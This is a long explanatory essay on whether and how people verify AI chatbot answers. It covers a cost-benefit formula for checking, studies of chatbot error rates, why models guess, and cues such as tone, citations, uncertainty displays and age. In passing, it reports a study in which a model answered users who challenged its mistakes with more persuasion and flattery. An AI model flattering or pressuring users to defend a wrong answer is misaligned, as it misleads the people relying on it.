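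Arms control also suggests that checks can build trust. In August 1988, Lajoie led the team that watched the first destruction of a Soviet missile under the treaty, at a secret test site near Volgograd. When it began to rain, several of his inspectors sheltered inside the missile's canister. Four years earlier, when he was a military attaché, he would have been in serious trouble for going within 100 miles of the site.

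A retired electrician could similarly test a chatbot by asking it twenty questions about wiring. A good result would give him grounds to trust it about wiring, but little reason to trust it about blood thinners. The result would also go out of date. Nguyen points out that Google Search can change without its users knowing, and so can a chatbot. Users can't inspect a chatbot for such changes the way a climber can inspect an old rope for wear.

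The encyclopedia describes another kind of caution that is compatible with trust. Parents who lend a teenager the car can buy extra insurance against a crash without questioning the teenager's driving. Similarly, someone who has asked a chatbot about visa rules can book a refundable ticket in case the answer is wrong.

"Trust but verify" therefore makes sense if the trust and the checking apply to different things. A woman can trust a chatbot about films and check what it tells her about medicines, or trust it in general and test it occasionally. On Nguyen's account, she can't both trust and verify every answer. His account also implies that doubt is a poor signal for when to check, because people who trust a source tend to dismiss their doubts. She would do better to decide in advance which kinds of question she will always check, as pilots run through a checklist even in an aircraft they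 have flown for years.

### The argument for checking

A rule can make sense and still be bad advice. The case for this one rests on five premises:

1. AI information tools sometimes give wrong answers.
2. The reader often can't tell from the answer.
3. An independent source would reveal the error.
4. Checking costs less than the harm to be expected from not checking.
5. The user is the right person to do it.

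Nobody seriously disputes that AI tools make mistakes, and there is good reason to think that readers miss them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, mentions a book about AI and truth that contained several made-up or misattributed quotations, and a reporter on the AI beat who lost his job over quotations that an AI tool had invented. These cases don't show how often specialists make such mistakes, but they do show that people who know about AI can still miss its errors. Knowing the subject helps more, but people mostly ask about things they don't know. Better tools don't necessarily make the remaining errors easier to see. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that hearing an iceberg is mostly under water doesn't make anyone feel better. Absurd answers are easy to notice, so the errors readers miss tend to be the ones that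 sound plausible.

The weakest factual premise is that an independent source would reveal the error. That happens only if the reader finds and understands such a source and the source is right. Arguing with the chatbot is no substitute for checking a source. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged an AI model's mistakes and the model responded with more persuasion, including flattery.

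Another objection is that the second source may itself be AI-written, which would make checking much less useful, though still worthwhile. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time, and a good source exposes 90% of its errors and never contradicts a right answer. When the source agrees with the tool, the chance that the answer is wrong drops from 10% to about 1%. If 30% of the pages a reader finds are AI-written and repeat the tool's mistakes, checking exposes only 63% of the errors, and agreement lowers the chance of a wrong answer only to about 4%.

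The best reply is to choose sources written independently of the AI answer, such as the pension authority's own rules, but this is becoming harder. Axios reports that AI note-taking tools are moving quickly into health care and that, in a Yale study, their drafts often left out important details such as how long a symptom had lasted. A patient who compares a chatbot's answer with her medical record may be comparing two AI texts, although a clinician should have corrected the record.

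### When a check is worth making

Critics also point out that checking everything removes the benefit of the tool. Axios notes that double-checking can use up the hours AI saved. For example, if the woman with the sore knee is going to read the leaflet anyway, she could read it without asking AI first.

This is a fair objection to checking everything, but some answers are much easier to check than to find. When a chatbot identifies a half-remembered film, a glance at the cast list settles the matter. For other answers, the sensible course is to check only when

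$$p \times d \times H > c.$$

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that checking would catch the error, *H* the harm from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the burden of checking. The left-hand side is the average harm a check prevents. If *d* is close to zero, checking is a waste of time, however dangerous the error is.

Suppose a user asks an AI tool for a cake recipe and a drug dose. The tool is wrong 10% of the time on both, and checking catches 90% of the errors. A check takes five minutes, which she values at one dollar. A ruined cake costs her 10 dollars. A wrong dose that puts her in hospital costs 20,000 dollars, a figure that is surely too low but is enough for the comparison. The table shows what a check is worth at this error rate and at lower ones.

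| Chance that the answer is wrong | Worth of checking the recipe (dollars) | Worth of checking the dose (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 180 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 18 |
| 0.001% | under 0.01 | 0.18 |

The recipe is not quite worth checking even if the tool is wrong 10% of the time. The dose is worth checking unless the tool is wrong less than once in 18,000 answers. She doesn't need to know the error rate precisely, because the dose is worth checking at any plausible rate and a wrong decision about whether to check the recipe would do her very little harm. However, the harm depends more on the particular question than on its general subject. Instructions for canning green beans at home are also a recipe, and a mistake in them can cause botulism.

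The formula leaves out the chance that a bad second source will lead her to drop a right answer, which makes checking look somewhat better than it is. It also leaves out what she learns about the tool by checking, which makes checking look worse than it is. Looking up an occasional recipe may therefore be worthwhile even if the ruined cakes it prevents don't justify the effort.

As AI tools improve, each check is worth less, and the person checking finds errors less often. Suppose she asks five questions about medicines a week and checks every answer. If 10% are wrong, she catches about 23 errors a year. If 0.1% are wrong, she catches about one every four years. In the dose example, each check at the lower error rate is still worth 18 dollars to her, but nearly all of them will feel pointless.

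Axios suggests that people might stop checking altogether if AI becomes accurate enough. That would be sensible for recipes, but for medication doses, a small improvement in accuracy could leave people worse off if it led them to stop checking. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and people check 80% of answers and catch 90% of the errors in those. They accept wrong answers 2.8% of the time. If the error rate falls to 5% and they stop checking, that rises to 5%. The error rate would have to fall below 2.8% for them to be safer than they were when they checked.

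### Who should do the checking

The notice under the chatbot leaves the effort of checking, *c*, to the user. There are some reasons for this arrangement. The user decides whether to take the tablet, and she may be the only one who knows that she has weak kidneys and takes warfarin. No company could have a person review every answer before it appears.

But much of what users check is the same for everyone. If a million people ask whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and each spends a dollar's worth of time checking the answer, the checking costs a million dollars. The AI's maker could spend far less by paying pharmacists to check and correct the answers to the most common questions about medicines. A familiar principle in the economics of accidents puts the duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which for common questions is usually the maker.

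The burden of checking also falls unevenly on users. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work they do to make the tools usable. About a third reported problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, and 91.5% of this group said they verified the tools' answers, compared with 80.8% of the others. Oyemike and colleagues treat this as work that poor answers impose on users, although people who check more will also find more errors. Checking is harder where mobile data is expensive and local reference works are scarce. It is also harder for a housebound man of 85 with failing eyesight than for a man whose daughter is a pharmacist.

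Users also often fail to verify AI answers. Axios cites March 2026 research which found that service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. People who use AI at home also have nobody paying attention to the errors.

At least one tribunal has refused to put the whole duty of checking answers on the user. In 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. But that chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own fares. It is harder to hold the maker of a general chatbot responsible, because it can't know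 every company's rules.

Makers should be responsible for facts that are the same for everyone, especially where errors are dangerous, and users should check whether an answer fits their own circumstances. The missile treaty suggests that makers should also help users check. The Soviets first told Lajoie's agency that the SS-20 was too unstable to leave its canister, but they eventually took one out and let the inspectors measure it. Verification depended on such cooperation from the inspected side. A company that asks its users to check important information should likewise give them something to check it against, such as a link to a page that supports the answer.

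## How people judge whether an AI answer is right

Nobody checks every AI answer, so people judge most of them by cues. They consider whether an answer fits what they already know, how confident it sounds, how long it is and whether it has links, as well as the tool's past accuracy and reputation. A cue helps only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones.

### How often the tools are wrong

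In October 2026, researchers asked seven chatbots and AI search tools real voters' questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the American broadcaster NPR, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone, for example, to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

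Error rates vary widely with the questions. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed 57% of the financial questions in one test. In Oumi's tests, Google's AI Overviews got 15% of answers wrong in October 2025 and 9% in February 2026. The Decoder points out that at least one AI model had already answered each of Oumi's questions wrong, so AI Overviews probably do better on ordinary searches. Oumi also graded the answers with an AI program, which makes mistakes too.

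Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall on difficult questions, shows whether a tool guesses or declines when it lacks the answer, which a plain error rate doesn't. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a refusal counts as zero. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score (54, against 46 for Claude). The table gives rounded figures for the two models, inferred from the published scores.

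| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right answers as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Gemini gives wrong answers about a fifth as often as Claude, so it is safer for someone who will act on whatever the tool tells her. Claude would be the better choice for someone who loses nothing by a wrong answer, such as a pub-quiz player.

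### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose someone has to sort a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods. A language model can do the sorting if we count as true every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The two kinds of error are then related, roughly, by

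$$\text{share of errors in what it writes} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{share of statements it sorts wrongly}.$$

Misspellings break familiar patterns, so a model can reliably tell them from correct spellings and rarely misspells a word. But if someone's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the true date from the other 364. The model can then tell true statements about that birthday from false ones little better than chance, and almost any date it writes will be wrong, even if the training text contains no falsehoods. A model could avoid such errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text very poorly.

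Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests reward guessing because they give a wrong answer the same score as a blank. On Artificial Analysis's test, a wrong answer loses a point, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a harder version, from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Some of that gain may come from wider knowledge, but Gemini gave few wrong answers, which suggests that developers have also trained some models to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change their scoring because they doubt that a few hallucination tests can outweigh the many that reward guessing.

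### Fit with what people already know

People can reject a wrong answer without looking anything up if it conflicts with something they know. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Ten replies were accurate and five were not. Between 62% and 87% of participants accepted each accurate reply, and between 11% and 36% accepted each inaccurate one. Participants trusted the inaccurate replies less, by about two points on a seven-point scale. Age, gender, health literacy and earlier use of chatbots made no clear difference.

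On average, participants' acceptance of accurate replies was more than 50 points higher than their acceptance of inaccurate ones. That is far better than the 10-point gap in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, although they counted only cases in which people had first disagreed with the AI. The medical errors were also very different. Only 11% of participants accepted a reply that told the user to ignore his heartburn because heartburn "is never dangerous". Three times as many accepted one that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, as a sensible friend might.

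Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the replies themselves, without having a clinician confirm it. All participants saw the replies in the same order, and accuracy, tone and disclaimers did not vary independently, so the study can't isolate the effect of any of these. Participants also reported only what they would do in an imaginary situation. Just 19 of them were 55 or over, and the researchers planned to recruit nobody over 65. The lack of an age difference is therefore very weak evidence about older adults.

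People do much worse on subjects they know little about. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 Americans with a median age of 34 estimate the chance that answers from language models, which are now old, were right. The questions ranged from school physics to trivia. The researchers measured how often a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants did so about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from someone who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones.

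Participants who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging answers about it. When people overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy, but this is weak evidence of misplaced trust. The study deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so they got only 50 to 63% right. A participant used to a more reliable chatbot would have seemed overconfident on these questions even if her everyday trust was reasonable. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

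Answers that fit what people already know are more likely to be right, but this test works best on subjects where people need the least help. The Decoder mentions an AI Overview that said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986, an error hardly any reader would have sensed. Dan Klein told Axios that AI systems are "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines.

### Tone and disclaimers

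A doctor who hesitates is usually less certain than one who doesn't, so it makes sense to listen for hesitation in people. A chatbot's normal wording is much less informative. Steyvers and colleagues read the probability that each model internally assigned to its answer being right. When a right answer was paired at random with a wrong one, the probability was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about the models' reliability that people reading their explanations did not get.

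Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons. The people who rate answers during training may prefer detailed and convincing ones, so the model learns to write them. Or a model that has already produced an answer may then write whatever text best supports it.

The researchers then made the models begin their explanations with a statement that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Participants' confidence rose and fell with the wording. When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still didn't get more of the multiple-choice questions right, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one, though outside the experiment they could have looked it up.

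In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the tone of a reply made almost no difference to how confident participants thought it sounded. On a scale from 1 to 7, confidently worded replies averaged 4.9 and tentative ones 5.0. But accurate replies averaged 5.4 and inaccurate ones 4.0, with about the same gap whether the wording was confident or tentative. Participants may have first decided whether a reply made sense, then heard it as more confident if it did.

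These results may differ because the AI answers expressed doubt in different ways. The tentative medical replies used mild phrases such as "It's probably just eye strain", which people often say without meaning to express much doubt. The models in the other experiment opened with a plain admission of doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues describe earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...".

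Disclaimers had mixed effects in the medical study. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 88% for replies without one. The comparison is unfair because six of the seven replies with disclaimers were accurate, but only half of the other eight were, so people had less reason to want a second opinion on the replies with disclaimers. A standard disclaimer also can't help people tell good answers from bad if the company puts it under every answer.

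### Length

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how much the models wrote. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in short explanations than in the bare answer, and most confident in long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong. They scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the bare answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

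Length is a reasonable cue to knowledge in human writing, because someone who can write 100 sensible words about colliding carts has probably studied some physics. But a language model can write 100 fluent words about anything. A longer answer also contains more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has only an 82% chance of being entirely right.

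### Citations

Links to sources make people trust an AI answer more, even when the links are invalid. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults the answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw the answers alone, and others saw them with links that were either valid or invalid (for example, invented or broken). Participants rated each answer for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Invalid links raised trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend as much as valid links did. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree.

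Participants could click on the links, and those who saw references clicked more. But the researchers measured what people thought of the answers, and nobody had to act on them. The effect was also clear only for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, not for those about vaccines or health care. A false reference may therefore not have the same effect on someone asking about her own tablets.

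*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also reports that citations significantly raise trust. But Ryser and colleagues note that trust typically falls when people check the references and find them inaccurate, and some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants became suspicious of the AI because its links were broken. Citations therefore mislead mainly people who take them as proof that someone has already checked the answer.

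Even genuine links are a weak sign of accuracy. Between Oumi's two rounds of tests, AI Overviews became more accurate, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The New York Times, which commissioned the tests, said this makes the answers hard to check, as quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*

The kind of source an AI answer cites is a weak guide to whether the answer is correct. Facebook appeared as a source in 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones. If 91% of all answers are correct, then an answer that cites Facebook is correct about 88% of the time. A reader who rejected every such answer would reject roughly seven correct answers for each incorrect one.

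### Showing the model's uncertainty

Models have some internal measure of their own reliability, which developers could show to users. This is harder when a single answer contains both well-known facts and guesses. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of displaying uncertainty on 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of an AI answer. Half of the AI answers were wrong. Everyone saw the same text, but one group also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the doubtful words shaded red. A fourth group saw no information about uncertainty. Participants could open links or search the web before they decided.

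| Display | Agreed when the AI was right (%) | Agreed when the AI was wrong (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 51.7 | 31.0 |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6 | 55.1 | 21.5 |
| Score for each step | 82.0 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| Shaded words | 88.6 | 57.3 | 31.3 |

None of the displays clearly increased the difference in the last column, as a display that helped people spot errors would have. The lower figure for the whole-answer score may be due to chance. Shaded words raised people's overall agreement with the AI by about six points, but agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. In all four groups, participants got between 62% and 66% of the questions right.

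Participants checked answers less often when they saw the diagram of reasoning steps. With no display of uncertainty, they clicked a link for about 56% of the answers and searched the web for 34%. With the diagram, these figures fell to 32% and 25%. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI had summarised "all key information". The diagram's scores came from the same model that wrote the answer, so people had partly replaced an independent check with the AI's rating of its own answer.

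The displays may have failed because the scores were poor. Language models' confidence scores are often too high for wrong answers, and the researchers left this flaw in to keep the test realistic. Shading is also ambiguous, since a model may give a word a low probability because the fact is doubtful or only because several other words would have fitted equally well. Some participants used the shading to decide what to look up, but opinions of it were divided.

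Li and Aral also tried colouring parts of the text, with orange for low confidence and green for high. This made people trust the answers less, even when some of the text was green. In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment, none of the displays changed people's stated confidence in the AI. The results may differ because most of Li and Aral's questions were about public policy and gave people nothing to solve. Neither experiment focused on older adults, and everyone in the medical one had a degree and had used language models. People new to chatbots might well find a diagram of probabilities harder to use.

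### Reputation

People who have not yet used a tool can judge it only by its reputation and appearance. Meng and colleagues heard many such judgments when they interviewed Chinese users of health wearables aged 61 to 76. One participant chose a device that cost over 300 yuan over one with a similar display for about 70, because "You get what you pay for." Another didn't dare use lesser-known brands but felt that big ones wouldn't cut corners. A third had no idea how "AI sleep analysis" worked but thought it sounded more advanced.

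Li and Aral found that people trusted the same text slightly less when they believed AI had written it than when they saw it as ordinary search results, but this result did not hold up in one of their statistical checks.

A chatbot's good reputation can help people judge its answers if it concerns the subject they are asking about. In the voting study, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. According to Bot Mutiny, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Yet a Claude model gave the most correct answers in Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall. The two tests may have used different versions of Claude, but voters would not usually know which version they had. Someone who chose a chatbot for its general knowledge could have picked one of the worst for registration deadlines.

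Popularity can be an even less informative sign that an answer is right. Li and Aral told some participants what percentage of users had found an answer helpful, but they picked the percentages at random, from either 65 to 95% or 5 to 35%. Participants trusted the answers with high percentages more.

### Why experience teaches so little

A long record of good answers should be the best cue, and it does work when people see how each answer turns out. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people's trust in a system grew if it was right at least 70% of the time and fell if it was not.

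Finer distinctions are hard to learn even with perfect feedback. Nizri and colleagues showed people 20 rain forecasts, each with a percentage, and then showed them whether it had rained. Some people saw well-calibrated forecasts and some saw overconfident ones. For one group, the researchers picked the outcomes at random, so the forecasts were useless. The groups reported about the same level of trust in the system. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. But 20 days is also very little time to learn whether it rains on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast.

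People who ask a chatbot for facts get much less feedback than this. Nothing happens to someone who believes that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987. The error rate that a user sees is therefore

$$\text{actual error rate} \times \text{share of errors she notices}.$$

Suppose a tool gets 10% of answers wrong and a user notices one in five of those errors. After 200 questions, she has received 20 wrong answers but noticed only four, so the tool seems 98% accurate to her. Another 200 questions will only make her surer of this. If the developers then fix exactly the kinds of error she can notice, she will see no errors at all, even though the tool will still be wrong 8% of the time.

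People may also misjudge what a chatbot is good at. A retired electrician will catch many of its mistakes about wiring but few of its mistakes about medicines, so he could easily conclude that it is better at medicine. The results of following an answer can be misleading too. If a woman who takes warfarin follows a chatbot's bad advice and takes ibuprofen for her knee, she will probably not have a serious bleed that day, so the advice will seem right to her.

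Among the chatbot users in Ryser and colleagues' survey, most of them fairly young, 68% said they had come across false answers and 14% weren't sure. One unsure user wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Over half of those who said they had noticed errors recognised them by the poor quality of the content, so they would have missed a well-written error. When asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% of users reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss.

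Wearable readings should be easier to judge than chatbot answers, because people can compare a reading with how they feel. Meng and colleagues' participants, who had all used their devices for at least four months, did this regularly. One took a poor sleep score seriously only on days they felt tired. Another had found the device accurate during a run but sometimes strange when sitting still, and trusted it accordingly. This is close to what Lee and See recommend, since the participants based their trust on a particular function rather than the whole device.

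But these users had adjusted their trust without understanding what the devices could measure. One user suspected that a device showing only a heart rate might be showing made-up data. The same user preferred another device for its curves and graphs, but admitted to not really knowing what they meant. Others took fast updates as a sign of constant monitoring, or lost trust in a device because it was slow or uncomfortable. Some of these signs do bear on accuracy, since a dropped connection can cause gaps in the data, but a device with a smooth display may still have a poor sensor.

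Checking a reading against how one feels has a deeper flaw. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a person who believes a high reading only when she feels unwell will dismiss the warnings she most needs and learn nothing new from the device. Meng and colleagues did not test the devices, so we don't know whether the participants' rules made their judgments better or worse. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pension deadline can't check the answer against how she feels, and may discover a mistake only after the deadline has passed.

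## How checking differs by age and generation

In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues with 1,485 people aged 18 to 77, older Americans were more likely than younger ones to say they would check an AI answer about medicines, and less likely to say they would check one about cooking. Across a mixture of subjects, the two differences roughly cancelled out. These results do not fit well with the common belief that older people accept any answer a machine gives them. But age itself may not explain the differences, because a 70-year-old also grew up with newspapers instead of smartphones and probably takes more medicines than a 25-year-old.

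### Age, cohort and stakes

Suppose a 2026 survey finds that 70-year-olds check AI answers 20 percentage points more often than 30-year-olds do. This could be an age effect, in which people grow more careful as they get older. Today's 30-year-olds would then check more by 2066, when they are 70. Or it could be a cohort effect, in which people born in 1956 picked up habits that people born in 1996 never learned. In that case, today's 30-year-olds would still check less at 70 than today's 70-year-olds do.

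The survey can't tell these apart, because anyone who is a year older was also born a year earlier. Suppose each year of age adds *a* points to a person's checking and each later year of birth adds *b*. Apart from a constant, a survey in year *Y* then finds

$$\text{checking} = a \times \text{age} + b \times (Y - \text{age}) = (a - b) \times \text{age} + bY.$$

Everyone answers in the same year, so the survey can measure only *a* − *b*, however large the sample. In this example the difference is half a point. *a* could be 0.5 and *b* zero, or *a* could be zero and *b* −0.5. It is even possible that *a* is −0.5 and *b* is −1, in which case people check less as they age, but each generation checks much less than the one before.

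Repeating the survey in 2036 would help, but by then people of all ages might check more, perhaps because of a scandal over a chatbot's medical advice. If *c* is the yearly change of this kind, adding any number to both *a* and *b* and subtracting it from *c* leaves every prediction the same. Researchers therefore have to assume something they can't learn from the surveys, for example that *c* is close to zero.

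The effect of stakes is easier to separate from age. If 70-year-olds check more because they take more medicines, a 30-year-old on the same medicines should check just as often. A researcher could test this in a single survey by asking people about their prescriptions.

### Twenty answers, four generations

Cohn and colleagues compared roughly equal numbers of Gen Z (aged 18 to 26), Millennials (27 to 42), Gen X (43 to 57) and Baby Boomers (58 to 77). The age ranges match the generations' birth years in about 2023, when chatbots were still new to most people. All the participants had used voice technology. Each participant clicked to send 20 ready-made questions about cooking, travel, careers, health conditions and medicines. One was about taking Topamax, a drug for epilepsy and migraine, with the painkiller Tylenol. The answers appeared to come from a language model, but the researchers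 had prepared them. Participants rated each answer's accuracy and risk, and said whether they would check it with another source (no, maybe or yes).

People of all ages were more inclined to check medical answers than answers on other topics, and the difference was larger among older people. For each topic, the table gives an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a firmer "yes" between people one standard deviation apart in age. That is about 17 years, judging by the ages of the four groups. The last column illustrates what the ratios mean, assuming that half of 40-year-olds would check.

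| Subject | Odds ratio for about 17 more years of age | Share of 74-year-olds who would check, if half of 40-year-olds would |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1.40 | 66% |
| Health conditions | 1.15 | 57% |
| Careers | 0.91 | 45% |
| Travel | 0.89 | 44% |
| Cooking | 0.76 | 37% |

These ratios are relative to the average effect of age across all five subjects, which was too small to detect. That average depends on which subjects the researchers chose. If they had asked only about medicines, they would have reported that older people check more, and if they had asked only about recipes, that older people check less. The differences between subjects remained after the researchers adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender.

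Cohn and colleagues suggest that older people check medical answers because they have more at stake, since most people over 60 have at least one health condition and many take several medicines. The same reasoning applies to career answers, because a retired person loses nothing from bad advice about job interviews. But the participants' risk ratings support this explanation only in part. When people rated an answer one point riskier, their odds of checking it roughly doubled, yet the age differences remained after the researchers accounted for these ratings.

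The explanation could still be right. Participants may have rated the risk to people in general but decided whether to check based on the risk to themselves. Checking may also be easier for people who collect a prescription every month and can ask the pharmacist then. The analysis didn't account for people's health, so it can't show whether the explanation is correct.

The age difference in how often people check AI answers about cooking may have more to do with knowledge than with stakes. Someone who has roasted chickens for 50 years can tell whether an oven temperature is sensible, while a 22-year-old may have to look it up, so an older cook who checks less often isn't necessarily careless.

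To distinguish the effects of age from those of generation, the researchers compared statistical models that treated age as a continuous number with models that sorted people into the four generations. Continuous age gave a better fit for checking, while generations gave a better fit for ratings of accuracy. This comparison shows whether a difference grows steadily with age or in jumps, but not what causes it. A habit that died out gradually between people born in 1950 and those born in 2000 would look like a steady trend, and an effect of ageing could easily produce a jump at retirement.

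### Trust, human-likeness and voice

Gen Z trusted the system least. Their odds of rating it more trustworthy were about a third below the average for all participants, while those of Baby Boomers were close to the average. But in the Polish social-media survey by Wójcik and colleagues, the oldest group had the lowest trust.

The middle generations, Millennials and Gen X, rated the answers as more accurate than average, while Gen Z and Baby Boomers rated them as less accurate. Yet Baby Boomers found the system more human-like than average. This combination counts against the worry that older people believe a chatbot because it seems human, although the differences in human-likeness were small. On a scale that ran to 25, Gen Z were about one point below the average and Baby Boomers half a point above it.

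About half of the participants heard a computer-generated voice read the answers aloud as the text appeared. At every age, they rated the same answers as slightly more accurate than people who only read them did. Introducing the answers with "Here's what I found" rather than "Here's what the system found" made no difference, perhaps because people stopped noticing the phrase after a few questions.

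Every answer in the experiment was true, as far as the researchers knew. The low accuracy ratings from Gen Z and Baby Boomers therefore showed undertrust, and there were no errors for a check to catch. With a real chatbot, the same wariness might have protected them. The experiment couldn't show which generation is better at telling good answers from bad, because it didn't set out to include any bad ones. Most of the researchers came from Google, which makes AI information tools. None of the results obviously favours the company, but it owns the data, so other researchers can't freely reanalyse them.

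### Stated and recorded checking

These participants also only said what they would do. Yazan and colleagues recorded the web pages that 199 people, aged 19 to 78, opened while answering six obscure factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199, 82 opened at least one page that was not an AI tool on every question, and 63 never opened one. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who generally trusted chatbots checked less.

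In this experiment, the question hardly affected whether people checked the answer, but in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, the subject mattered a great deal. The most likely reason is that all six questions here were trivia, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A right answer earned 10 pence, so nobody had much reason to check one answer more than another, and people who never check trivia may still check an answer about a medicine dose.

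The recordings could have shown whether older people really check more, but Yazan and colleagues left age out of their analysis. This was partly because older participants knew less about chatbots, and the effects of age and knowledge might have been hard to separate. But the correlation between the two was only −0.20, so age accounted for about 4% of the variation in knowledge, and the analysis could have included both.

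### Older people and automated machines

*Fake News through the Eyes of Three Generations of Russians* (2022) found that Gen Z, Millennials and an older generation all tended to agree that people over 60 readily trust fake news. The researchers say the facts don't support this, and that people tend to think those older or younger than themselves are credulous. The oldest generation was much less willing than the other two to say that people aged 51 to 60 readily trust fake news.

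Research on automation gives the belief some support. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier experiments in which older adults trusted imperfect machines too much and relied on them too heavily. The usual explanation is that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, declines with age. A person with less working memory may miss a machine's error or fail to connect it with an earlier one. Even if she notices the error, she may struggle to think of what to do instead.

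Surveys about self-driving cars suggest the opposite. When researchers asked Americans how they would feel if all cars drove themselves, 41% of older adults were very concerned about riding in one, compared with 21% of younger adults. But Rovira and colleagues point out that nobody could yet buy such a car, so people were judging something they knew only from the news and simpler driving aids. Many answers to polls about AI have the same weakness.

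Rovira and colleagues therefore gave people more information to judge by. They asked 86 younger adults (average age 28) and 52 adults aged 65 to 87 to read eight short stories about a self-driving car. In some, the car failed, for example by driving through a road closure marked only by a small cone. According to Cohn and colleagues' summary, neither age group trusted the car more overall, but younger people lowered their trust more when it failed. If that difference is real, it is worrying, because a person whose trust hardly responds to failure will keep relying on a machine that has stopped working properly.

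A 2022 experiment suggests that older people adjust their trust according to whether a system works. *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* concerns the displays that automated vehicles can use to signal to pedestrians. Elderly pedestrians trusted the displays more than younger ones did (5.17 against 4.29 on the researchers' scale). Average trust rose after the display worked properly and fell below its starting level after it malfunctioned, and the size of these changes did not differ significantly between the age groups.

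Even if older people overtrust automation, the finding may not apply to chatbots. A person supervising a machine has to notice a fault while it is happening, which depends heavily on working memory. A chatbot's written answer stays on the screen, so the reader can take an hour over it or show it to a relative. A voice assistant is more like the older machines in this respect, because its answer is gone once spoken.

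### Sharing false news and recognising it

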